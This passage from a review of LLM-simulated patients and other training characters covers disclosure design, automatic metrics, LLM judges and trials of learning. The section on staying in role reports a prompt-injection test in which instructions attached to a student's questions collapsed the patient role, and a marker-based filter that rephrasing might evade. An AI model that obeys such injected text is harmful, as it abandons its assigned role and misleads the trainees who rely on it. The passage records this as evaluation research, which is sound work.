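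*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes a patient who opens up in response to the trainee's skill. After each turn, an LLM scores the trainee from 0 to 2 on exploration, such as asking open questions, and on three kinds of empathy: interpreting the patient's feelings, responding to them emotionally, and reflecting back what the patient has said. Apart from a little random variation, the software then adds this amount to a running total:

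0.2 × (0.15 + interpretation + emotional reaction + reflection + 3 × exploration)

The patient is guarded until the total reaches 4.5, moderately open from there to 10, and fully open after that. The LLM doesn't receive the most sensitive facts until the patient is fully open, so it can't reveal them early.

The weights are based on an analysis of about 2,000 hours of real therapy, but they let a trainee get the patient to open up quickly without showing empathy. A trainee who shows no skill gains 0.03 points per turn and needs 150 turns to get past the guarded stage. One who asks excellent open questions but shows no empathy gains 1.23 points per turn, and the patient is fully open after nine turns. By then, a patient called Sam may talk about a relative's suicide. Nothing the trainee says can lower the total, so insults carry no penalty. A beginner might learn from this that asking questions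 is enough, even without empathy.

Twenty clinicians and students held 80 conversations with this patient and with a simpler version that ran on the same LLM. The adaptive patient disclosed more as the conversation went on, while the simpler version's disclosure stayed flat. Part of this difference came from the design, because the simpler version had all the sensitive material from the first turn. The trainee's exploration accounted for almost all of the adaptive patient's response, and the trainee's empathy accounted for very little.

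The study's four criteria are also useful for evaluating other systems. They cover whether disclosure responds to the trainee's behaviour, whether it builds gradually, whether the patient's words match the level of openness the software has set, and whether skilled trainees get a different response from unskilled ones. Checking each criterion separately helps locate a fault. If the software sets the patient to "guarded" and the patient reveals a trauma anyway, the developer should look at how the LLM writes the replies before changing the scoring.

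*PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) lets trust fall as well as rise. Trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4 and can move by 0.25 or 0.5 after each exchange. Each fact has its own trust threshold, so a client can talk freely about poor sleep while avoiding any mention of childhood. If a painful memory required a trust level of 3.5, the client could reveal it after four slightly helpful remarks, but one seriously clumsy remark would cancel the gain from two of them. The team based this on research into 212 real counselling sessions, in which trust tended to grow in small steps and fall in larger ones.

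### Characters who are too easy to deal with

Cook's physicians complained that simulated patients gave in too easily and took no offence, and counselling researchers describe the same fault. Sabour and colleagues report that simulated clients often accept a therapist's new way of looking at their problem without resistance and resolve their main difficulties in one session. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) traces this to the way developers train LLMs to comply with requests, which conflicts with playing someone who won't cooperate. Its solution is to train the LLM further on conversations with resistant clients.

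An LLM told to play a resistant client may resist a kind therapist as much as a dismissive one. In *PatientAct*, the software chooses a form of resistance that suits the moment, such as saying very little, changing the subject or pushing back directly. *EmoPatient* (2026), a simulator for practising conversations with patients who have advanced cancer, uses a separate component to guide the patient's emotions at each turn of the dialogue.

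Mohta's team leave fewer decisions to the LLM. A learning algorithm chooses one of 672 combinations of feeling (seven options), attitude to the clinician (four), kind of reply (eight) and strength (three), and the LLM only puts the choice into words. The patient can reveal hidden facts once its trust is high enough and the clinician has met a specific condition. The paper describes work in progress and reports no results. The algorithm learns partly from an LLM's ratings of the replies, so if that LLM gives agreeable patients higher ratings, the algorithm may learn to produce them.

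A character can seem real without being much of a challenge. In *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they said they had expertise in treating. They then interviewed four simulators playing that patient, for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. SimAI, the team's own simulator, uses a map of how a patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviour trigger one another. It had the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and readiness for training (4.40). But it scored lower than the best of the other simulators for how much it challenged the counsellor (3.63 compared with 3.90) and for consistency in the role (3.87 compared with 4.47).

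Raters with up to two years' experience also gave higher scores for challenge than more experienced raters did, although some of the groups were small. A panel of senior clinicians might therefore reject a patient as too easy when beginners would find the same patient hard enough. Evaluators assessing a character's difficulty should include people at the trainees' level, even if experts are better judges of realism.

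Making a character harder to talk to doesn't necessarily make the exercise better. In *When Avatars Have Personality* (2025), four physicians met two virtual patients, one extroverted and anxious, the other introverted and calm. Three found the anxious patient more realistic and the calm one harder to communicate with, but the group disagreed that the harder patient was more memorable or instructive. The study concludes that difficulty has to feel authentic. This is plausible, since a patient may be hard to talk to only because the software gives dull answers. However, the opinions of four physicians aren't enough to establish it.

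The same fault appears outside health care. In *Building Scaffolding Dialogue Data with LLM-Simulated Novices* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 models played inexperienced university teachers seeking advice. Eighteen experienced teaching coaches held 123 typed conversations with them through a tool called SimInstruct. The team built the tool to collect examples of good coaching, but the simulated novices' faults would matter just as much if coaches used it to practise.

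The simulated novices were sometimes too direct about their problems and gave too little context. A real teacher might say only that a seminar "isn't working", and leave the coach to find out that the students haven't done the reading. When the researchers compared four of the generated conversations with four recorded coaching sessions, the real sessions scored slightly higher on every criterion, including the depth of the novice's questions.

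Two design choices may have made these novices look better or easier than they should. Coaches could delete conversations they found unrealistic, so the worst ones may be missing. The developers also varied four of the five main personality traits but left out neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and distress, because they considered it irrelevant. Yet coaches might need to practise with anxious or defensive teachers. Personality did affect the coaches' behaviour. They wrote about 87 more words per conversation to extroverted novices than to introverted ones.

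### Staying in role

A simulated character leaves the role when it speaks as an assistant, a clinician or a teacher. Sometimes this is obvious, as when Holderried's patient asked the student "How can I help you?" It can also look like good teaching. If a student asks Maria whether she might have appendicitis and she replies, "Good thought, but that pain is usually lower down," she is acting as a tutor. The comment might be useful after the interview, but during it the student needs a patient who doesn't know this.

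Harada tested whether inserted instructions could make the patient change roles or reveal the diagnosis. In some interviews, the instruction was added to the student's questions. In others, a similar instruction was inside a reference note, such as software might retrieve from a collection of case material. Harada ran both tests again with a filter that removed suspicious text before the LLM received it. Each version of the test had 100 interviews.

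When instructions were attached to the student's question, the score for case facts fell from 0.947 to 0.098. Instructions in the reference notes had no visible effect (0.946). The filter raised the score for the attached instructions back to 0.945, but it looked for preset markers, so a student who phrased the instruction differently might get past it. Harada presents the filter as a simple starting point, not a complete defence. The small LLM in this study may also be easier to mislead than current ones.

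Harada's automatic counts would have been misleading on their own. The software recorded no refusals, requests for clarification or departures from the role in any interview, even when the patient had stopped giving nearly all of the case facts. Harada describes this behavior as a collapse of the patient role, so the software probably failed to detect it.

The number of forbidden disclosures was also misleading. It fell from 0.60 to 0.03 per interview when the attached instructions took effect, because the patient had stopped talking about the case and had little to disclose. Once the filter restored the patient's answers, the number returned to 0.61. Evaluators should therefore read disclosure counts alongside the score for case facts, and also read some of the transcripts.

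### How realistic a beginner's character should be

Designers of simulated characters can aim for as much realism as possible or deliberately simplify the character for beginners. Sabour's team argue for realism because trainees who practise with cooperative clients don't encounter realistic resistance and may be unprepared for it at work. On this view, evaluators should compare the character's resistance and disclosure with recordings of real sessions, and ask experienced clinicians whether the behaviour is believable.

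The case for simplifying simulated patients is that beginners need to see the effect of what they do. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* treats the patient's response as feedback that trainees need to learn what works. The patient's developers also want realism, but their patient is more predictable than real people. Some real clients say little to an excellent therapist or tell a poor one everything, and a beginner who met one of them first could draw the wrong conclusion.

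Evaluators who accept this argument would measure whether good technique gets a better response than bad technique, and whether a beginner can succeed at all. They would also check that the difficulty setting works. In the adaptive patient, the 0.2 in the formula is a "difficulty multiplier", and doubling it halves the number of turns a trainee needs to reach each level. If the setting works, the same trainees should get further with this easier version, and skilled trainees should still do better than unskilled ones.

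Teachers can partly combine the two approaches, because they don't have to simplify everything at once. Mohammadi's team keep the difficulty of the conversation separate from the clinical facts, so a patient can interrupt or demand certainty without having new symptoms. For a first exercise in history taking, Maria could be calm, take no medicines and have no allergies, but still wait for the student to ask what brings on the pain. If she volunteered that it comes after fatty meals, the student would no longer be practising the skill. Later versions could add her worry about an ulcer, then impatience, then a reluctance to answer until the student has listened to her.

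## Automatic measures and LLM judges

A simulator that generates new dialogue in every conversation produces more than experts can read. *DischargeBench*, which tests how well LLMs explain discharge instructions to simulated patients, involved 12,800 conversations. At ten minutes per transcript, one physician would need more than 2,100 hours to read them all, and would have to start again whenever the supplier changed the LLM. Evaluators therefore have software score most of the dialogue and ask people to check a sample.

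The software may count features of the text, compare each reply with one a person gave, or check facts against the case sheet. It may also send the transcript and a scoring guide to an LLM judge, an LLM that scores dialogue in place of a human rater.

### Predictability and word overlap

Text statistics need nothing but the transcript. The simplest are counts, such as words per reply. Perplexity, a more elaborate one, measures how predictable a text is. A language model goes through the text and gives each word a probability, p, based on the words before it. For N words,

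perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If every word had a probability of 1 in 11, the perplexity would be 11. A low perplexity means that the text is predictable to the model, which has little to do with whether it is true. "He's four" and "He's forty" may be equally predictable, but an emergency call-taker would give different first-aid instructions for each.

Measures of word overlap compare a generated reply with a reference reply, so they can score a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose the reference comes from a person playing Maria, the patient with gallstones, who said her pain had lasted "about three weeks now". The wrong answer "about three months now" would score higher than the right answer "twenty days or so", because it shares three of the reference's four words and the right answer shares none.

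### Sim911: emergency callers

In *Sim911*, Chen, Chason and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of measure on a simulator in which GPT-4o plays people calling the emergency services in Nashville. For each call, the software takes as input an incident, such as a crash in bad weather, and a type of caller, such as an anxious child. It retrieves similar calls from an archive for GPT-4o to draw on, then checks each reply before the trainee receives it.

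The team asked the simulated caller scripted versions of the call-taker's questions from 2,641 real calls and compared the results with the original calls. They also tested GPT-4o without the retrieval, instructions and checks.

| Measure | GPT-4o alone | Full system | A fault that would hardly affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 62.0 | 11.1 | The caller gives the wrong age for the victim |
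| Word overlap with the real call (METEOR, 0 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.85 | One digit of the house number is wrong |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.88 | 0.94 | A panicking caller never repeats a word |
| Addresses that Google Maps could find | 61% | 99% | The address is real but across town from the incident |
| Calls that matched the assigned incident | 82% | 98% | The caller describes a fatal crash quite calmly |

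The overlap score of 0.85 is suspiciously high. METEOR gives credit for synonyms and for words with the same stem, but two people reporting the same crash would still choose very different words. The simulated caller also lacked details such as the car's number plate. Retrieval may explain the score. The archive and the test calls came from the same department and the same period, so unless the team kept them apart, the software could have retrieved the same call its output was compared with. With retrieval switched off, the overlap fell to 0.19 and perplexity rose to 57.

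Chen and colleagues count a more varied vocabulary as better, but a less varied one may be more realistic. In the study of ten LLMs playing respiratory patients, the human patients repeated themselves more than the LLMs did, and someone shouting "please hurry, please" probably repeats themselves even more.

The map check is the most useful of the five, because nobody can send an ambulance to a street that doesn't exist. But it would penalize a caller who doesn't know where they are, even though getting a location from such a caller is an important part of the job.

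The classifier that produced the figure for matching the incident had also filtered the replies during the call, so a mismatch it couldn't recognise would pass both times. Ten people from the department rated the simulator's realism at 4.5 out of 5, but they rated the system as a whole, so their ratings don't show whether the calls with better automatic scores sounded more real.

### DeEscalWild: a judge that deducts points

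In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play civilians in tense encounters with the police. They collected transcripts of 1,500 real encounters from online videos and kept 150 for testing. In the main test, each model received the real officer's lines one at a time and wrote the civilian's replies.

The scores of their best model, a version of Qwen 2.5, show how little a comparison with the real reply can reveal. Training raised its METEOR score from 0.16 to 0.19, the same as Sim911 without retrieval. Its BERTScore, which compares meanings using embeddings, rose from 0.86 to 0.88. Yet the replies changed a great deal. Ordered out of a car, the untrained model said, "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request," and the trained one said, "I ain't getting out!" The two replies mean nearly the same thing, but only the second sounds like a driver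 angry about being stopped.

An LLM judge registered the difference, and its realism score rose from 35 to 62 out of 100. The judge compares the generated dialogue with the real encounter and the civilian's profile. It starts from 100 and deducts points for three kinds of fault:

- The civilian's mood changes implausibly, for example from fury to obedience for no reason.
- The language is too polished, polite or grammatical for someone under stress.
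- The civilian's behaviour doesn't fit the profile, the situation or what has happened so far.

A list of deductions is easy to understand, but a fault that isn't on it may go unpenalized. For example, a civilian who sounds mildly bored throughout loses no points for implausible changes of mood. Something similar happened when a police de-escalation trainer and a crisis-intervention specialist rated five models in 12 of the encounters. They rated a trained Llama model below Gemini 2.5 Flash (3.66 against 3.90 out of 5), partly because some of its replies were emotionally flat. On the full benchmark, the judge scored Llama three points higher than Gemini.

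Otherwise, the judge's scores agreed well with the experts' ratings, with a correlation of 0.81, but this may overstate the judge's ability. The experts gave both untrained models less than 2.3 and all the others at least 3.6, so if Hasan and colleagues calculated the correlation across models, a judge could do well just by recognising the two untrained ones. The experts' agreement with each other averaged 0.73 (weighted kappa), but it was lowest, at 0.58, on whether the civilian's emotions followed a realistic course. The first item on the judge's list is similar, so the experts' ratings are the least reliable standard for that item.

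The judge's scores also depend on how the test is run. The untrained Qwen model scored 35 when the officer's lines were fixed, and 61 when another LLM played the officer and could respond to what the civilian said. A developer who set the pass mark at 60 would reject the model after the first test and accept it after the second.

### Checking claims against the record

Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, built simulated patients who forget dates, ramble and use everyday words for their illnesses. The purpose was to test LLM doctors, but the method would also suit a training simulator. The patient must be able to say "sugar" for diabetes without being free to invent a disease, so software checks every reply:

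1. An LLM splits the reply into separate medical claims, such as "takes a diabetes medicine", and ignores everything else.
2. For each claim, the software finds the five closest entries in an index of medical terms, which marks the ones that belong to this patient.
3. The LLM compares the claim with these entries and with the patient's record, then passes it or labels it a fabrication.
4. If any claim is a fabrication, the LLM writes a new reply, with up to two further attempts.

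A physician and a nurse read 300 conversations and found no invented symptoms or contradictions of the record in 93.3% of them. The rate of invention, measured with an LLM judge, was 6.7% with these checks, 17.8% with a simpler check that didn't use the index, and 24.2% with no checks. Average realism fell slightly, from 4.18 out of 5 without checks to 4.05 with them.

The 93.3% refers to whole conversations, although the paper also calls the 24.2% a share of responses. The difference matters because if 6.7% of individual replies contained inventions, about half of all ten-reply conversations could be affected.

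The check has gaps that matter more in teaching than in testing LLM doctors. A claim about a drug can pass if the patient takes another drug of the same class. Maria takes ibuprofen, so she could probably say "naproxen" and still pass, which would spoil an exercise in taking an accurate medication history. The check can detect a patient who reveals the diagnosis, but not one who volunteers other facts too early. If Maria listed all her symptoms, medicines and allergies in answer to "Hello", every claim would match her record and pass.

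### Comparing a judge with people

To validate an LLM judge, evaluators have at least two people independently rate the same conversations, following the same instructions as the judge. They measure how well the people agree with each other, then how well the judge agrees with the people. They use agreement between people as the standard because qualities such as realism have no correct rating to check against, and no judge can match two physicians who rate the same conversation differently.

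The table shows this comparison for two studies. Its rows use different statistics, so figures can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Study | Question | Between people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansouri and colleagues | Did the patient stay true to the record? | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Mansouri and colleagues | Was the patient realistic? | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| *DischargeBench* | Did the conversation cover each topic? | 0.69 | 0.60 |
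| *DischargeBench* | Did the patient's answers match the discharge note? | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| *DischargeBench* | Was the advice harmful? | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| *DischargeBench* | Which conversations were better? | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Mansouri's judge, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with the clinicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Gemma 4 31B, the judge in *DischargeBench*, fell further short of the agreement between human raters on most questions. That judge scored the LLM giving the instructions, not the simulated patient, but the validation works the same way. Evaluators need to validate a judge separately for each quality they want to measure. For example, the judge Lu's team used for negotiation dialogue matched people's overall ratings fairly well but hardly matched their ratings of how natural the generated lines were.

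In the last row, the judge seems to have done better than the physicians, which can happen because each physician's rating contains error. Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.34, as Cook's authenticity ratings did. Two physicians' ratings would correlate at about 0.34, but a judge whose scores matched the true quality of every conversation would correlate with either physician at √0.34, or 0.58. Exceeding such a low correlation between physicians is therefore only weak evidence that a judge is good. In *DischargeBench*, the physicians' correlation was so uncertain that the true figure could have been zero. Two other LLM judges did about as well as Gemma (0.28 and 0.29), so the developers saw no benefit in using a panel of judges.

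In *DischargeBench*, a majority of three physicians confirmed only 17 of the 35 pieces of advice that the judge, Gemma, had called harmful. They also considered 4 of the 30 that it had called appropriate to be harmful. The paper concludes that the judge exaggerates harm more often than it misses it. But the developers had deliberately chosen many pieces of advice that the judge called harmful for the physicians to review, and these are rare in ordinary use. If the judge called 20 pieces of advice in 1,000 harmful and the rest appropriate, the same error rates would produce about 10 false alarms and 130 missed harms. The estimate of 130 is unreliable because it is based on only 30 pieces of advice, but evaluators need to check what a judge approves as well as what it flags.

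Evaluators learn very little from validating a judge that approves everything. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Role-Consistent Clinical Dialogue for Education?*, separate LLMs played a doctor, a nurse and a patient in 25 emergency department conversations, and an LLM judge found all 25 usable for teaching. Two people with clinical experience rated ten of the conversations. Agreement was substantial on whether the characters kept to their roles, but only moderate on the other qualities, including realism and usability. A program that always answered "usable" would have given the same verdicts as the judge. Even if the judge was right every time, up to 12% of such conversations could be unusable, by the rule of three.

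### Leniency, familiar style and shared blind spots

GPT-4 Turbo rated the wording and tone of patients it had simulated a full point higher than the physicians in Cook's study did. If a judge overrates all dialogue equally, evaluators can subtract the difference. Correction is harder if it overrates only certain kinds of dialogue, such as text in its own style. LLMs tend to write complete, polite sentences, so a judge that favors its own style would reward one of the faults that experts most often find in simulated characters.

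Hasan's team guard against this by deducting points for polish and by using judges from two model families, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Their scores allow a small test of favouritism. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the five trained models 1.2 to 1.5 points higher than GPT-5.4 did and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.3 points higher, so it showed no preference for its own family.

LLM judges from different model families can still make the same mistake. Both of these judges preferred the Llama model that the experts had marked down, so comparing one judge with the other would not have revealed the error.

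The risk is greater when the same model writes and checks the dialogue. An LLM that has learned something false about gallstones may have Maria say it and then approve it. Llama 3.1 70B did both jobs in VeriSim. When Mansouri and colleagues gave both to Qwen 2.5 72B, the rate of invention hardly changed, at 7.1%, which they take as evidence that the result doesn't depend on one model family. But Qwen was still checking its own dialogue, and having each model check the other's patients would have been a better test of shared blind spots. Their stronger evidence comes from 200 claims that experts had labelled, about 80 of them as fabrications. The checker caught 90% of the fabrications, and 93% of the claims it flagged were fabrications.

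Automatic checks can also penalise behaviour that trainees need to see. In *DischargeBench*, a small LLM monitored the simulated patient and stopped the conversation if the patient persistently broke character. With distrustful patients, 16.9% of conversations failed to finish properly, compared with 2.2% with neutral patients. Distrustful patients may have broken character more often, or the monitor may have treated their lack of cooperation as a fault. In a training simulator, a monitor that made this mistake would stop conversations with difficult patients.

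### Planting errors to test the scores

Another way to test a judge is to introduce a fault and see whether the score falls. *When Rubrics Fail*, from September 2026, did this with three benchmarks for medical LLMs. In each, an LLM grader marks answers to medical questions against a rubric, which lists criteria such as telling the patient when to seek urgent care.

The researchers had OpenAI's o3 answer the questions. Another LLM then inserted one error into a copy of each answer and left the rest almost unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. In one answer about a child's ear infection, for example, the LLM changed the recommended painkiller to aspirin, which can cause a dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in children. Software checked the size of each edit, and an LLM checked that the error could affect the patient's care.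 The grader then scored the original and the altered answer separately.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs of answers, two reviewers to each pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous that wrong doses would, yet on HealthBench the original scored higher than the answer with the wrong dose in only 19.9% of pairs. When the altered answer told a patient to wait instead of getting help, the original scored higher in 72.8% of pairs. Someone writing a rubric can anticipate that mistake, but can't list every dose that might be wrong.

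Specific criteria help weaker graders most. In a separate experiment, a small model, Qwen3-14B, graded pairs of true and false answers. With a general rubric that included criteria such as medical accuracy, it scored the false answer higher in 47% of the hardest pairs and the true answer higher in 26%. With a rubric listing particular facts, it scored the true answer higher 71% of the time.

The researchers also tried checking each claim against search results. Among 380 pairs that had received equal scores, the check flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those flags may have been correct.

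### Planting errors in a simulator's dialogue

*When Rubrics Fail* tests medical answers, not simulated characters, so its percentages don't measure how often a judge would miss Maria's mistakes. Maria is easier to evaluate in one respect, because her case sheet already lists the specific facts to check. But a simulated patient can also make mistakes that a medical answer can't, such as revealing something too early or knowing her own diagnosis.

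To run the test on a simulator, evaluators would take transcripts that people had already checked and plant one fault in a copy of each, such as changing "three weeks" to "two months" or having Maria say that food eases her pain. They would also adjust any later lines that depended on the change, including the student's, so that the judge couldn't detect the fault from an unrelated inconsistency. The judge would then score both versions in separate sessions, and the evaluators would count how often the score fell for each kind of fault.

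Some of the planted faults should be medically correct statements that contradict the case sheet, such as Maria saying that milk doesn't heal ulcers, because a judge that rewards good medical information may raise her score. Evaluators also need to test harmless changes, such as replacing "three weeks" with "twenty days or so", to measure how often the judge marks down an acceptable reply.

If the judge flags individual replies, these results can correct its error count:

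true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of planted errors caught − false alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 4% of Maria's replies and has a false alarm rate of 2%. The true error rate is about 2.6% if the judge catches 80% of planted errors, but about 5.3% if it catches only 40%. Both estimates assume that planted errors are as easy to catch as real ones. An LLM's own errors may be harder to catch because they tend to fit the conversation around them. Evaluators should therefore also test the judge on some real errors that people have found in earlier transcripts.

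## Whether trainees learn from the dialogue

Trainees use a simulator to get better at their work, so the most direct test of its dialogue is whether they improve. High dialogue scores can't show this, because a trainee can have a believable conversation and learn nothing from it, or pick up a bad habit. Even an LLM judge that caught every planted error would measure only the simulated character's replies.

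For the trial in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) chose simulated patients that counsellors had already rated at least 6 out of 7 as training partners. The 94 novice counsellors in the trial also rated the patients highly, with averages of 6.1 to 6.3 out of 7 for authenticity. Yet the novices who practised with these patients without feedback showed less empathy afterwards than before.

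### Five kinds of outcome

Researchers who ask whether a simulator "works" may be measuring any of five things.

| Outcome | Usual measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Trainees rate how useful or enjoyable the practice was | An easy patient may be the most enjoyable |
| Confidence | Trainees rate their own ability | Weak trainees often overrate themselves |
| Performance inside the simulator | Experts or software score the practice conversations | Trainees may learn what works only on the software |
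| Performance on an independent test | Examiners score a new task, often with a human actor | The test may cover a small part of the job |
| Performance in real work | Researchers observe trainees with real patients or clients | Much besides the training affects the result |

Only improvement on an independent test or in real work counts as transfer, although papers sometimes give the other three outcomes names that suggest they count too. The review *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education* (2026) includes a study in which 20 medical students interviewed both an LLM patient and human standardized patients. The study reported "educational effectiveness", but measured it by the students' own ratings. They rated the LLM patient higher for improving their clinical reasoning (4.41 against 3.97 out of 5), which doesn't establish that their reasoning improved.

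### What feedback added to practice

In the trial by Louie's team, each novice had three typed conversations with patients played by GPT-4o: a 10-minute test, 20 minutes of practice and another 10-minute test. The researchers randomly chose some novices to get feedback during the practice from a second LLM, which commented on each of their messages and suggested better wording. Software then classified the messages in the two tests. The table shows the change from the first test to the second, in percentage points.

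| Share of the novice's messages | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Strong reflection of what the patient said | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

Feedback made a difference of 15 points (0.72 standard deviations) to empathy, which is large for 20 minutes of training. Poor suggestions became rarer both with and without feedback, and by almost the same amount.

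Louie and colleagues trace both results partly to the dialogue. The simulated patients had instructions to resist suggestions, so novices learned to make fewer of them. But the patients reacted in much the same way to empathetic and unempathetic messages, so novices had no reason to stay empathetic. Authenticity ratings would not reveal this fault, because each reply can sound natural even if the patient would have said the same thing to a less empathetic counsellor.

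The order of the patients may also explain the fall in empathy. Everyone met the same three patients in the same order, and the last was less open about feelings, so novices may have asked for information instead. This can't explain the gap between the groups, since both met this patient. The trial is therefore better evidence that feedback helps than that practice alone does harm.

Even the benefit of feedback may be somewhat overstated. The LLM that gave the feedback and the software that scored the tests were both trained on the same expert-annotated conversations, so the feedback steered novices towards what the software counted. Both tests also used simulated patients, so they measured performance inside the simulator.

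A patient who responded to empathy might still teach it without any feedback, though Louie's team doubt it. They think such a patient may be enough to discourage a bad habit, but that novices need explicit advice to adopt a better one.

### Confidence without skill

The novices who practised without feedback became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings, by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7. A trial that measured only confidence would have recorded this as a success. However, the novices had tended to underrate themselves relative to their measured skill before the practice, and they tended to overrate themselves afterwards.

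Merla (2026), a pilot study at the University of Foggia, used confidence as the main outcome. The 56 students, who were training for technical jobs in diagnosis, took a 20-hour communication course. Half practised with a patient played by ChatGPT's voice mode, and half did role-play with human facilitators. The ChatGPT group scored 5.74 points higher on a questionnaire about confidence in their ability to communicate (95% confidence interval 3.08 to 8.40), a difference of 1.18 standard deviations. The groups did not differ in how anxious they felt about communicating.

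Merla surveyed the students only once, seven days after the course, so the study can't show how much either group changed or how long the difference lasted. The Italian translation of the questionnaire had also not been validated. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed this much from the start, so the ChatGPT patient probably did make students feel more capable, but Merla did not test whether they communicated better.

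A much larger study found the opposite for the same kind of outcome. Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation*, compared human actors with an AI patient that students spoke to. Among 378 students, self-rated communication skills improved with both, but less with the AI patient.

### Performance with a simulated patient

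Yanagita and Uehara (2026) had two specialist doctors score the students' interviews instead of asking the students to score themselves. At Chiba University Hospital in Japan, 48 fifth-year medical students each interviewed patients with depression and appendicitis twice, once by typing to GPT-4o and once by talking to a physician who played the patient. Half started with GPT-4o and half with the physician, with at least three days in between.

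The students averaged 23.9 with the human patient and 22.7 with GPT-4o, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. They were equally satisfied with both (5.9 and 6.0 out of 7) and felt more actively engaged with GPT-4o, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in performance.

The gap may have causes other than the dialogue. The specialists watched videos of the spoken interviews but read logs of the typed ones, where a student can't show concern through tone of voice or facial expression. Students also heard comments after each interview with the human patient, so they could use advice from the first case in the second, but they got no comments on the typed interviews until they had finished both. In *Utility of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Japanese Medical Interview Training* (2025), qualified doctors also scored lower with a typed GPT patient, and the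 paper likewise suggests that typing made empathy harder to express.

Yanagita and Uehara point out that they measured performance during the interviews, not what students learned from them. A student may do badly with an awkward patient but learn a lot from the interview. To compare learning, researchers would have to let one group practise with GPT-4o and another with a human, then give both the same test.

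### Trials with an independent test

Lavigne, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Standardized Clinical Examination Training on OSCE Performance*, tested students with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a series of short timed tasks that examiners score against a checklist. The 247 students were early in their hospital training. For two and a half months, all of them had their usual training, and half also had access to a GPT-4 patient simulator.

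The median exam score was 11.4 out of 20 for students with the simulator and 10.7 for the others. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0 to 1.2, so the true benefit could be anywhere from negligible to nearly twice the estimate.

The design makes the result more convincing than its size alone would. In *Artificial intelligence based clinical exam training significantly improved medical students’ standardized clinical exam performance* (Xi, 2026), the examiners didn't know which students had used the simulator. All students also did a station on examining the ear, a skill typed conversation can't teach, and the groups did not differ on it. If the simulator group had simply been more able or more motivated, it would probably have done better at that station too.

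But the simulator offered 16 extra cases, with a score and written comments after each, and the other students got no equivalent. The gain could have come from the dialogue, the comments or the extra practice. Some students in the comparison group may also have used other AI tools, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, tested 51 health-care students and practising clinicians in conversations with human actors before and after training. Some participants spent 30 minutes talking to SOPHIE, an animated patient with incurable lung cancer, and getting feedback. The rest spent the same time reading about the same skills. Four raters then scored recordings of the conversations with the actors, without knowing who had practised with SOPHIE or which conversation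 came first.

The SOPHIE group's score rose from 0.52 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reading group's rose from 0.59 to 0.65. The difference in improvement, 0.09, was statistically clear. However, the SOPHIE group started lower and finished only 0.02 ahead. People who score low on a first test tend to score higher on a second even without training, so part of the extra improvement may have come from the unequal start. The second test was on the same day, so the trial didn't measure whether the skills lasted.

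The longest trial found no clear benefit. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) studied the simulator that O'Malley built at St Andrews. They assigned students by coin toss, giving 22 access to the simulator for three months on top of their normal course, while 28 took only the course. They then compared the students' communication scores in ordinary exams taken a year apart.

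Scores relative to the pass mark rose by 11.0 points in the simulator group and 6.1 in the other group. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the simulator group's extra gain at 4.4 points, with a confidence interval from −13.6 to 22.4. Since scores had a standard deviation of about 22, the result is compatible with moderate harm, no effect or a very large benefit. Thirteen of the 50 students didn't fully follow the study's instructions, which may have diluted any effect. Students who used the simulator rated it 7.6 out of 10.

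Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier trial of 56 students in which those who practised with GPT patients scored 86.8 in an exam, against 73.6 for those who did ordinary role-play. A gap that wide is inconsistent with the larger trial by Lavigne's team and probably overstates the benefit to expect in most courses.

Borckardt and colleagues made an unusually close comparison of how much students learned from the same three cases, presented either as text or as patients to interview in a simulator. Of the 74 students who enrolled, 58 finished. Those who interviewed the patients answered 79% of the questions about the cases correctly, while those who read the text answered 64% correctly. The interview group also gained more on a general test about pain management. The trial can't separate the effect of the dialogue from that of working actively on a case or spending longer on it. Two of the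 researchers founded the company that sells the simulator.

All these tests took place in classrooms, in exams or with actors. A 2026 scoping review, *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, found no study that followed learners from practice with AI to real patients. Research has also concentrated on history-taking, which students practised in 20 of the 23 studies in *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* (2025). None of the 23 covered building a relationship with the patient.

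### Does more realism bring more learning?

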